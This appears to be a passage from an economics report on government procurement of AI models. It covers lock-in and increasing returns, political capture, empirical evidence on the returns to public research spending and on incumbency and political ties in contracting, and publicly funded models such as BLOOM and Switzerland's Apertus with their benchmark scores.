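Switching costs discourage individual buyers from changing products, and increasing returns can keep a whole market on one product. A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it. The standard model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which grew out of a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). One of Arthur's examples is the QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought it, so typists learnt it and teachers taught it, and other manufacturers then had to copy it.

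In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time in random order and make a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them start with a preference for A and half for B. Each adoption improves the technology for those who come later. While the two are nearly level, people follow their own tastes, and the lead moves back and forth like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. But someone who prefers A will choose B anyway once

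n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, a and b are what A and B would be worth to this person if nobody else used them, and r is the extra value from each earlier adopter. Once the lead is large enough, every later adopter chooses the leader, so its lead keeps growing. One technology will almost certainly take the whole market eventually. Knowing everyone's tastes is not enough to predict which one, and the winner may be the worse of the two.

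A government contract can act as a head start. Suppose technologies A and B compete, and the first to lead by ten adopters wins the market. If they start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If a contract gives A the first six adopters, A's chance rises to 80%. The same contract would achieve nothing after the market has settled. Arthur notes that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, and that a large enough subsidy drives out the leader instead of restoring a balance.

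*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 2009, first printed in 1990) applies the theory to a case where the state was the early adopter. Reactors cooled with ordinary water came to dominate the market, although Cowan reports that engineers consider them inferior to other designs. He attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted them for submarines.

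The effects of an AI contract could spread in similar ways. A contractor that exchanges documents or software with an agency has reason to use the agency's assistant. Schools may teach the tool that their pupils will find in public offices. A security certificate that a vendor earns for one government customer may reassure other customers, including banks and hospitals, and the vendor can spread the cost of obtaining it over all of them. Klemperer observes that government procurement matters more than usual in markets where buyers need to coordinate. Eyre argues that the US government can shape markets because it is the world's largest single buyer, with over $92 billion spent on information technology in 2021.

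One AI model may not take the whole market, however. Arthur found that competing technologies can coexist if the gains from further adoption run out, and that they normally share the market if wider use pushes costs up. Inference partly fits the second case, because each request takes up scarce chips. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged both the history of the keyboard example and the importance of such effects in general, though Klemperer thinks they are probably in the minority on the general point. AI vendors also have many private customers, whereas the Navy was choosing a reactor before a commercial market existed. A public contract seems more likely to set the default for contractors and other regulated organisations than for everyone.

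### Two directions of political capture

So far the vendors and officials have acted for ordinary commercial reasons. Political capture means that public decisions come to serve private interests, or that a supplier's product comes to serve the interests of those in office. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the usual starting point on the subject, opens by calling the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Vendors can try to win favourable decisions from the state, and officials can threaten unfavourable ones to influence what vendors supply.

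Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry seeks and obtains regulation and benefits most from it. ProMarket (2021) traces his explanation to the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a small group of producers organises more easily than a large number of consumers. The same reasoning applies to contracts. If a government overpays an AI vendor by $150 million, the vendor gains the full amount and has a strong reason to lobby for the deal, while each of 150 million taxpayers loses one dollar and has hardly any reason to find out about it.

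Stigler's theory is easy to overstate, and a later article in ProMarket lists his words "as a rule" as his first mistake. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which even rules that do some good can favour large firms because they can more easily afford the paperwork. His examples are the safety tests for new drugs and the US banking reforms of 2010. Security approval for AI could also keep small vendors out, even if no company lobbied for it.

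For this reason, neither a company's lobbying nor a long run of contracts proves capture, since the best vendor would also win often and could afford lobbyists. Awards that price and performance cannot explain would be stronger evidence, such as a well-connected vendor beating a cheaper bid that tested equally well, or a requirement listing features that only one product has. Officials choosing models in blind tests, or well-connected vendors regularly losing to better ones, would count against capture. Researchers can also look for favour statistically. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital Measurement through Procurement* models US federal contracts as auctions in which firms differ in costs and other characteristics, an approach that could help measure how much those other characteristics matter.

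Officials can also use contracts to change how vendors behave, and American presidents have long done so openly. Eyre lists many examples. In 1941 President Roosevelt required defence contractors not to discriminate by race. Carter later used contracts to restrain wages and prices, George W. Bush to make contractors tell workers about their right not to join a union, and Obama to secure paid sick leave. Courts upheld every one of these orders that reached them, but they later split over Biden's Covid-19 vaccine requirement. The particular risk with AI is that a contract condition may change what a model tells people about politics. If the vendor sells everyone the same model, the change would also reach the public.

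Lock-in raises the prices a government pays, but it also gives the vendor some protection against this threat, because dropping its model would disrupt the government's own work. That protection is weak if the officials who make the threat do not have to deal with the disruption. A vendor that relies on public contracts for much of its income is more exposed than one with many private customers.

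Evidence that officials had punished a vendor would include a cancellation soon after a public quarrel, with no performance failure to explain it, or a new condition that they applied only to that vendor. Evidence against punishment would include a security fault that officials had recorded before the quarrel, or a rule that they had published in advance and applied to every bidder. To test whether officials had influenced a model, researchers could ask it the same political questions before and after a contract, and compare its answers with those of models from companies without one. If all the models changed in the same way over that period, the contract would be an unlikely cause. The lack of a written demand would prove little, because a vendor that wants to keep its contract may change its model before anyone asks.

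## Statistical studies of what public research spending returns

Economists have theoretical reasons to expect too little private research, but theory alone cannot show how much a government gains by funding more. They have tried to estimate that gain from past spending, mostly on health, energy, space and defence. None of the main studies estimates the return on AI spending separately, so applying their results to AI models takes some judgement.

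### Why the return is hard to measure

Governments tend to fund research that already looks promising. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, give the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that grew partly out of research on cell signalling. Its success may have led both public agencies and companies to spend more on that field. Company patents would then have risen alongside public funding even if the public money had achieved nothing. Conversely, if a government props up industries whose research is shrinking, its money will look less useful than it is.

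Benefits may also take a decade to appear, or turn up in a different field. Some grants pay for work that a company would have done anyway, so counting what the recipients invent isn't enough.

Awarding grants by lottery would solve much of this, but agencies are usually reluctant to run experiments. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determined who got the money.

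### Grants just above and below the line

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants to small energy firms. Officials at the US Department of Energy rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office sets the cutoff. Competitions average about 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. A firm that narrowly wins should be much like one that narrowly loses, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

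The first-stage grants, of up to $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to a draft of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). A later report on more than 4,500 applicants, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), found that winners had 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have otherwise. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, rose by about 250%.

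Second-stage grants of up to $1 million were much less effective, producing fewer patents per dollar and no measurable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants to compare near-winners with near-losers, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. This method should overstate the grants' benefits, which makes the weak result more convincing. But the applicant pool was unusual, because almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that these were disproportionately firms that had found venture capital.

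The first-stage grants seem to work by helping firms that are short of money. The effect on patents was larger for young firms and fell by about 20% with each previous award. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* adds that grants for natural gas and coal technologies had no measurable effect, perhaps because those firms could already raise money.

Other cutoff studies disagree about whether grants work. *The causal effects of R&D grants* contrasts Howell's result with a 2014 Italian study by Bronzini and Iachini that found no effect. The recipients may explain the difference, since Howell describes the Italian ones as large firms. Santoleri's *The effects of R&D grants* found sizeable benefits in a multi-country scheme for small and medium-sized firms, with private returns comparable to those of the US programme. Firms that received only a mark of quality,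 without money, did no better afterwards, so the benefit came from the money rather than the prestige of winning.

Azoulay and his co-authors used a similar cutoff to study health research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Near the cutoff, success is largely a matter of luck. Suppose a research area has ten applications close to the cutoff and would be expected to win five grants. If it wins seven, at an average of $1.6 million each, it has received a windfall of $3.2 million. The study compares later company patents in lucky and unlucky areas.

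An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 more company patents. This figure counts all patents in related areas, including those that do not cite NIH work, so it already allows for any private research that the grants displaced. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to five patents. A less strict method that uses all the variation in funding gives a more precise estimate of 3.6. More than half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an evaluation limited to a programme's stated goal would have missed them.

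Azoulay and colleagues calculate that $10 million of funding leads to roughly $23 million in drug sales, but they decline to state a rate of return. Sales are a poor measure of social benefit because they leave out the value of better health beyond what patients and insurers pay, and they do not subtract what companies spend on developing and making the drugs.

### Effects on the whole economy

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of one programme may not represent public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked at the whole US economy instead. They collected the budgets that Congress approved from 1947 to 2019 for the five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending, and found 257 large changes. They read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason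 for each change, and excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions. The rest had motives such as beating the Soviet Union to the Moon or fighting cancer, which are less likely to depend on how the economy was about to perform.

They measure success by total factor productivity, the amount businesses produce from given quantities of labour and capital. Civilian research budgets had no significant effect on it for several years, but the effect was clear after 8 to 15 years. A budget increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%.

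Part of that increase came indirectly, through extra spending on schools, roads and other infrastructure. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian research returned between 140% and 210%. A simplified version of the calculation is

return = e × Y/K

where K is the stock of civilian research capital, Y is the economy's yearly output, and e is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in K. Their estimate of e is about 0.06, and K has averaged 3.9% of output since the war, so the return is 0.06/0.039, or roughly 150%. Each extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.50 to yearly output, before subtracting the value that the capital loses as it ages.

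That is an enormous return, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. The range of 140% to 210% comes from different ways of doing the calculation and doesn't reflect the full statistical uncertainty. NASA accounts for some of the largest budget changes, and although productivity rises by a similar amount without them, the estimate becomes much less certain. According to the paper, error margins over such long periods also tend to be too narrow. But *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) reached a compatible result from company records and patents. It found that a 1% decline in the spillovers from public research lowers firms' productivity growth by 0.03% to 0.08%. It is reasonable to conclude that civilian research has paid for itself several times over, but not to put much weight on the exact figure.

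Fieldhouse and Mertens found a different pattern for defence research. It seemed to raise productivity between about two and eight years after a budget increase, but they found no lasting gain within 15 years. One likely reason is secrecy, and another is that defence money goes mostly to development, the work of turning knowledge into products, while civilian money pays for more basic research. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

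### Does public money replace private research?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used defence budgets to answer this question. Wars, terrorist attacks and the end of the Cold War changed military research spending for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of particular industries. Aerospace always receives much more of this money than textiles, so a change in the defence budget affects some industries far more than others. The study compared 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and followed about 12,500 French firms.

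Researchers found that public money drew in private research instead of displacing it. A 10% increase in government research funding for an industry led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research the next year. Among French firms, the estimated increase was about 1.2%, and less certain. Public funding may increase private spending because it pays for laboratories and skills that a company can reuse, or because it helps companies that cannot borrow.

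The percentages imply very different amounts of private spending for each unit of public money. At the average levels in the international data, an extra public dollar brought in $6 of private research. The French estimate is €0.85 per euro. In US aerospace, where the government pays for much of the research, Moretti and colleagues attribute $1.9 billion of private spending in 2002 to $3 billion of defence research, or about 64 cents per dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens found still less for civilian research, at most 20 cents per federal dollar. For defence, they found that private spending rose by up to 85 cents per federal dollar after about five years, then fell by a similar amount. Both studies found that companies do not cut back at first, but the $6 figure looks much too high to use as a forecast.

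Government-funded research in an industry also generally led companies in the same industry in similar or nearby countries to spend more on research. A government that pays for open AI research should expect foreign companies to benefit too, which is a reason for several governments to split the cost.

When public research funding falls, private money does not fully make up for it. A study by Babina, Howell and three co-authors, summarised by NBER, followed researchers at 22 US universities. Cuts in federal funding nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-technology company and reduced publications, especially of basic and highly cited work. But the cuts doubled the chance that a researcher would be named on a patent, partly because companies took over the funding and kept the rights to the results. Counting only patents would therefore make the cuts look like a success. Innovation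 Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) finds that most research on these returns still relies on patents, wages and company growth. For AI, these measures would miss much of the value of a model or dataset that anyone can download.

### Higher pay for the same researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found in US survey data that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Some of the money therefore bought the same work at a higher price. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

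As a hypothetical example, suppose a public laboratory employs 500 researchers at $200,000 each, and its salary budget rises from $100 million to $110 million. At the old salary it could hire 50 more. If competition pushes pay up to $205,600, it can hire only 35, so treating the whole budget increase as extra research overstates the gain by 43%. A company laboratory that also employed 500 researchers on a fixed $100 million budget must match the new salary and can now afford only 486. Together, the two laboratories have gained only 21 researchers. Public money can therefore displace private research even at companies that receive none of it.

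Moretti and his co-authors found a milder pattern, in which public funding was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their pay, though most of their causal estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. The time it takes to train new researchers probably explains some of the disagreement. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research budgets raised the number of new doctorates in science and engineering only after seven or eight years. Until then, employers mostly compete for existing researchers.

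Even a large correction would not undermine the case for civilian research. If the lower estimate of 140% were 50% too high, the true return would be about 93%. The correction may be smaller, because Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust spending for changes in research prices and measure productivity across all businesses, including any that lost staff.

Goolsbee studied a period when the US government paid for a large share of all research. In AI, the government employs few researchers compared with the leading companies, so a modest grant programme would probably do little to raise pay generally. The bigger difficulty would be hiring researchers at all. Chips would also be hard to get while supply is short. Funding doctoral places and training would eventually ease the shortage of researchers, but a rushed national project would have to bid for them immediately.

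Drawing researchers away from companies may sometimes do less harm than the example suggests. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, argue that established firms hire some researchers to hold back potential challengers. If AI companies do this, a public laboratory or a new firm might make better use of those researchers. But the argument concerns the US economy as a whole, so it does not show how common the practice is in AI.

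### What carries over to AI models

The evidence best supports public funding for published AI research and for training AI researchers, because this spending most resembles the civilian research that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied. Howell's work also provides good support for grants to young companies that cannot raise money. The case for subsidizing a leading AI developer is much weaker, because such a company resembles neither the small energy firms that benefited from grants nor a university laboratory.

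Estimates of how much private spending public money attracts apply poorly to AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent around forty times as much on capital goods in 2024 as the US government spent on AI. If a 10% rise in the government's spending caused a 5% rise in theirs, each additional public dollar would attract about $20 of private spending. An effect that large is implausible, because the companies' spending covers much besides research and depends far more on what they expect to earn from AI than on federal grants.

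Building a public model is harder to classify, because much of the work is development, as in defence research, but the results can be open, as in civilian research. A model that is out of date in two years cannot itself produce a gain that takes 8 to 15 years to appear, though the methods, data and skilled staff from building it might. AI research may pay off faster than space or health research did, but these studies provide no basis for estimating how much faster. They also report average returns over several decades, and additional spending may return less, especially if it duplicates something that companies already give away.

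These returns do not apply to spending on running a model for the public, because the studies measured the effects of research, not of providing a service.

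## Statistical studies of incumbents and political ties in procurement

A government may keep buying from the same company because switching would be expensive, because the company is good, or because it has political connections. A list of contract winners looks much the same in each case, so economists have searched for purchases where they can tell these explanations apart. None of the main studies concerns language models. The closest precedent is the mainframe, a large computer that, like today's leading AI models, came from a few vendors and required customers to build a lot around it.

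### Mainframes in the 1970s

*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990), an early version of the 1993 article on incumbents, uses federal inventories to work out which mainframes agency offices acquired from 1972 to 1983. The main sample has 559 purchases from the five largest vendors, by offices that had previously used one vendor's systems or none. A statistical model uses what each office already owned to estimate each vendor's chance of winning a purchase. It also allows for the kind and size of computer the office wanted and for whether the buyer was the Army, Navy, Air Force or a civilian agency, because people believed that some military branches favoured particular vendors.

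Offices that owned a vendor's mainframe were much more likely to buy from that vendor again. By Greenstein's estimates, if an office would otherwise have a 20% chance of choosing a vendor, having a three-year-old mainframe from that vendor raises the chance to about 71%. The amount of equipment an office had made little difference. This makes sense if most switching costs arose once, as when staff learn a new operating system, but also if switching costs were low and offices simply liked their vendors.

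IBM was the exception, which let Greenstein separate the two explanations. In industry surveys, about 90% of IBM's private customers stayed with it. Federal offices that had only IBM mainframes chose IBM again for 56% of their purchases, compared with 84% for the equivalent Honeywell offices and 73% for Univac offices. Many people blamed politics, since Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw computer purchasing, had a reputation for favouring IBM's rivals.

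Greenstein found a better explanation in IBM's own products. Many offices still had its 1400 series from the early 1960s, which was largely incompatible with the newer 360 and 370 families. IBM supplied a program that let the new machines imitate the old ones, but government auditors advised agencies to redesign their systems instead. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM, while an office with a 360 or 370 could upgrade fairly easily. If the chance of choosing IBM is again 20% at first, having a three-year-old 360 or 370 raises it to about 68%, almost as much as another vendor's mainframe raises that vendor's chance. Having an older type of IBM machine lowers it slightly, to about 17%.

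If offices had returned to IBM only because they liked its staff and service, owners of the old machines should have been loyal too. Compatibility therefore probably mattered in its own right. The test is not conclusive, because offices with a 360 or 370 had chosen IBM more recently and may have had needs that suited its current machines better. Greenstein accepts that no study of this kind can measure lock-in directly.

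An agency's experience with a vendor may also give the incumbent an advantage before bidding begins, by affecting whether the agency holds a competition at all. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that this experience, the value of the purchase and the number of possible vendors helped to explain when agencies bought mainframes without competitive bidding.

For AI, the mainframe evidence suggests that an incumbent's advantage depends on how well its new models work with what customers built for the old ones. If a vendor's next model disrupts an agency's prompts as badly as a rival's would, the agency has less reason to stay. Vendors replace models far more often than IBM replaced its computer families, so agencies get more chances to leave. But staff training, security approvals and database connections often carry over when an agency switches between models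 from the same vendor, so most AI upgrades are more like the move from IBM's 360 to the compatible 370.

### Narrow requirements and repeat winners

The way an agency describes what it wants can also affect who wins later. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies US Air Force research contracts for small firms. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Like Howell's earlier work on energy grants, the study compares firms on either side of the cutoff for winning. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the government's research programme for small businesses.

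Winning a conventional contract raised a firm's chance of winning repeated awards from that programme by 9.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.1%, but this estimate is imprecise. A larger set of conventional competitions from 2003 to 2016 gives firmer evidence, with a rise of 5.7 points compared with an average of 24%. Winning an open contract had no such effect. The conventional competitions seem to have encouraged firms that live on research awards without ever selling a product, which is a concern for officials.

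Open contracts also did more to get technology into use, although they paid about $50,000, compared with about $150,000 for conventional ones. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside the research programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Winning a conventional competition increased none of these. Open competitions attracted younger firms with more venture capital, but that does not explain the whole difference. Among 507 firms that had previously applied to a conventional competition, winning an open one still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 points.

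The evidence that narrow wording caused the repeat wins is weaker. Howell and colleagues measured how varied the proposals were within each conventional competition. Winners of competitions with more varied proposals produced more patents than winners of those with less varied ones, but were about equally likely to become repeat winners. The open competitions were also new, so their winners had had less time to win again, although nearly all open applicants in 2020 were still newcomers.

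An open competition can create a new incumbent. Anduril, a military technology company, won its first government contract in an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. The study counts later defence contracts as a success because they mean the military has adopted a firm's technology. But the next newcomer will have to compete with Anduril. Open requirements seem to help new companies enter the market, but there is little evidence yet on whether they make it easier to replace those companies later.

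### Why so few companies bid

If incumbents have an advantage, an obvious remedy is to find more bidders, but about 45% of federal contracts have only one bid, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Almost Half of Government Contracts Have No Competition?*, a talk by the economist Karam Kang. Even when any company may compete, the median number of bids is two, Kang says in Federal News Network's *Researchers at CMU say federal procurement could be more competitive*.

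Kang and Miller (2022), in *Winning by Default*, asked whether agencies lose much money this way. They modelled an agency that puts effort into finding sellers and then negotiates with them, and estimated the model from federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications. They concluded that extra bidders would bring much smaller benefits than one might expect. A seller can normally profit from knowing its own costs better than the agency does, but an agency that negotiates well can recover much of this profit even without a rival bid. Sellers capable of a given project also tend to have similar costs, so one more bidder is unlikely to be much cheaper.

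Extra bidders save an agency less when sellers' costs are similar, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose sellers' costs for a project are spread evenly between $950,000 and $1,050,000, and the agency can bargain the price down to the winner's cost. With one seller, it pays $1 million on average. A second seller saves it about $17,000 and a third about $8,000 more, which might not cover the staff time and delay of a larger competition. If costs ranged from $600,000 to $1.4 million, a second seller would save about $133,000. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Miller as saying that agencies would search harder for bidders if sellers' hidden costs varied more.

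A single bid is therefore weak evidence of either lock-in or favouritism. But the finding should not reassure an agency choosing its first AI model. Bargaining works only while the agency can credibly refuse the deal, and the switching-cost model predicts that refusing becomes harder once staff and software depend on the product. A second bidder that saves only $17,000 on the first contract may be worth far more if it is still a realistic alternative at renewal. Language models may also differ more in quality than in cost, in which case more bidders could help an agency find a better model even if the price hardly changed.

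### What political ties are worth

The best companies can also afford political connections, so the most useful studies examine moments when the value of a connection changed but the companies did not.

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, examined how government contracts changed after the 1994 US elections, when Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. Contracts increased substantially for companies whose boards had Republican connections and fell for companies with ties to the Democrats. The pattern held when the study controlled for industry and several other company characteristics. Part of it could still reflect new spending priorities, if the companies close to each party sold different things.

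*Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) compared past donors with other firms before and after Lithuania banned corporate donations. After the ban, donors' chance of winning a tender fell by five percentage points relative to the other firms. The pattern of bids and winning margins suggests that donors may have been getting inside information about the auctions. This would be hard to detect from the outside, since every tender would appear to have had a proper competition.

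The effect of donations can also depend on how a government buys. *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts*, a study of the Czech Republic, found that when a firm donated 10% more to a party, the value of its contracts rose by 0.5% to 0.6% if the party gained power and fell by a similar amount if the party lost power. Both effects appeared only where officials had more freedom to choose the winner, so strict procedures seem to offer some protection.

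These three studies show that ties affect who wins, but a government might have good reasons to prefer companies it knows. Officials may understand them better or find it easier to hold them to their promises. Schoenherr (2017), in *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions*, tested this in South Korea, where the president appoints the heads of state-owned firms. After Lee Myung-bak won the presidency in 2007, the number of state-owned firms run by people from his business school or his former company rose from 3 to 12, out of 42 in the study. This gave private companies whose chief executives came from the same school or company new connections to people who controlled large budgets.

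These connected companies' yearly government contracts grew more than those of other companies, by about 3% of their assets. Schoenherr also compared the same private company's dealings with different state firms at the same time, and found that the increase came from the state firms where the president had installed someone from the company's own network. A general improvement in the company, or a government policy that favoured it, should have brought in more work from the other state firms too.

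The connected companies then did worse work. In Schoenherr's records of building contracts, problems such as delays and construction mistakes were about 40 percentage points more likely when the new head of the state firm and the head of the private company shared a network, and cost increases were about 20 points more likely. When connected companies had contracts that began just before the new head arrived and continued afterwards, the quality was normal, but cost increases were still more common. The new heads therefore seem to have chosen unsuitable companies and also been generous in later negotiations. Schoenherr roughly estimates that contracts for companies in the president's networks wasted about 0.41% of South Korea's GDP a year, three-quarters of it through the choice of company.

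In Schoenherr's data, a university background shared by buyer and seller had similar effects even when it was unconnected to the president. The president mattered because he could put more members of his own networks in charge. Anyone looking for favouritism in AI contracts should therefore examine who runs the purchasing offices, as well as which executives appear in public with the head of government.

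Other studies also report large differences without establishing the cause. *The Lions Share* found that when US defence budgets grew, companies that lobbied received around a third more in contracts than those that did not, though it says its data cannot identify a causal link. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, reports that having former military personnel from the buying country in a company's management increases the value of its defence contracts by around 40%. These managers may bring useful knowledge as well as influence, so the 40% is not a measure of favouritism.

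*Valuing Ideological Customer Capital Measurement through Procurement* found that US companies politically aligned with the purchasing office were more likely to win contracts in office management but less likely to win them in transport and logistics. It is unsafe to assume that any of these figures applies to AI, but the better-designed studies make it plausible that a change of government could move AI contracts from one vendor to another without any change in the models.

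### When a contract also supplies data

Vendors can become stronger by learning from the contracts they win. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software to the police. This software improves when it has more video to learn from, and police forces differ widely in how much surveillance video they can collect. The study classifies contracts as data-rich or data-poor according to how much video the police force collects.

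Data-rich and data-poor contracts both bring money and prestige, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of the data. The study uses triple differences. It measures how a company's software output changed after a contract and compares that change between the two kinds of contract. A further comparison removes other differences between the two groups. Data-rich contracts led companies to develop substantially more commercial AI software. An earlier version of the study, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), also reports more software for government customers.

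Beraja and colleagues attribute this to data being shareable across uses. Video that trains a police system can also help train a product for shops or banks. The data is non-rival, like a public good, but the government has made it excludable by giving only its contractors access. The public gets better commercial products as a spillover, and the chosen companies get an advantage that rivals cannot buy. A government that looks only at the spillover will think it has found a cheap way to support innovation and will overlook the disadvantage to companies that lost the contract.

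The study does not show that the country gained overall. In its theoretical model, a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth, but it can also distort innovation, divert resources from other uses and infringe on civil liberties. Offering the same data to every qualified developer would keep more of the spillover and reduce the favouritism. This would suit weather records or published laws much better than police video, because wider access to the video would worsen the harm to privacy.

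A subscription to a language model may not involve such a transfer. If the contract forbids the vendor to train on what officials type and upload, the vendor gains revenue and a reference customer but little of the advantage that the Chinese companies had. It may still learn which tasks officials find the model useful for and where the model fails. If the contract allows training, the results from China become much more relevant, especially where the agency holds material that is not available on the internet.

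### Using these methods on AI subscriptions

Most of these studies would be hard to repeat for language models because there are few vendors and few separate purchasing decisions. Suppose well-connected vendors win 40% of their bids and others win 35%, a gap as large as the fall Baltrunaite found in Lithuania. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 1,500 bids from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A government-wide deal counts as only one decision and leaves no similar agencies outside the deal for comparison.

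Contract records also provide less information about AI subscriptions than about mainframes. A federal inventory showed which computer was in which office, but a subscription shows only that officials may use a model, and hundreds of them may have access without ever opening it. One contract may offer several companies' models through a single platform, or a model may be built into other software whose contract does not mention it. Greenstein excluded offices with several vendors' mainframes to keep the analysis simple, but offices with several vendors' AI models may be the most interesting to study. For example, an office might pay for three models but send nearly all its requests to one, and its contracts would not show that default.

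The mainframe study suggests a workable test. Vendors regularly retire old models, which forces customers to recheck their prompts and agents even if they stay with the same vendor. Researchers could compare agencies whose model is about to be retired with similar agencies whose model remains available. If many more of the first group move to a rival, the work of conversion probably helped keep them with their vendor before. If nearly all of them stay, they may prefer the vendor's models, or the remaining barriers may be security approvals and staff habits. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need records of which models officials actually used and blind tests of whether a rival's answers were as good.

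## Test results and usage of models built with public money

Public institutions have now trained enough language models to check whether models built with public money work well and whether anyone uses them, which the studies of past research spending do not show.

BLOOM was the first large attempt to build a model with public money. In 2022, more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. It covered 46 languages and had 176 billion parameters, or weights. Anyone could download it, but few people could run it because the files take up about 350 gigabytes. The researchers also trained it on only about two tokens per parameter. Developers have since found that smaller models trained on far more text work better and cost less to run.

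Governments may fund AI models to match the best company models, to give researchers a model they can fully inspect, to serve languages that companies neglect, or to have a fallback if a supplier withdraws. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Switzerland's Apertus project, as saying that the model is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Comparing it with those models still matters, because the case for a public option requires a service good enough to put pressure on companies.

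### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025, and version 1.5 of both in July 2026.

Much of the public support came as computing time. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and partner in the project, reports that the supercomputing centre gave over 10 million GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) to Apertus and related models. The board that oversees the federal universities also contributed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing time is worth about $20 million. It is roughly a tenth of what the centre's supercomputer, Alps, could supply in a year. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people disagree about giving one project so much of a shared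 resource.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes training data limited to openly available text and code with permissive licences. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. The team applied the requests in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, so it excluded even sites that had opted out only recently. It also removed personal details and toxic text.

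To stop the model reciting its training data, the team did not train it to predict about 2% of tokens, skipping the same ones whenever a passage recurred. Because the model never learned those tokens, it soon made errors when reproducing a passage. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

Critics of public AI ask who would choose a public model's values. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Among those with an opinion, average agreement was 97%. But few people oppose a principle like preventing harm, and agreeing with it doesn't show how they would want the model to handle a particular political dispute. To apply the charter, the team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers to controversial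 questions, so the values Apertus learned depended on how Qwen applied the charter.

### Test scores beside company models

The developers tested the first version of Apertus against other models that anyone can download. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models made by companies, and OLMo 2 is fully open like Apertus. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
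|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
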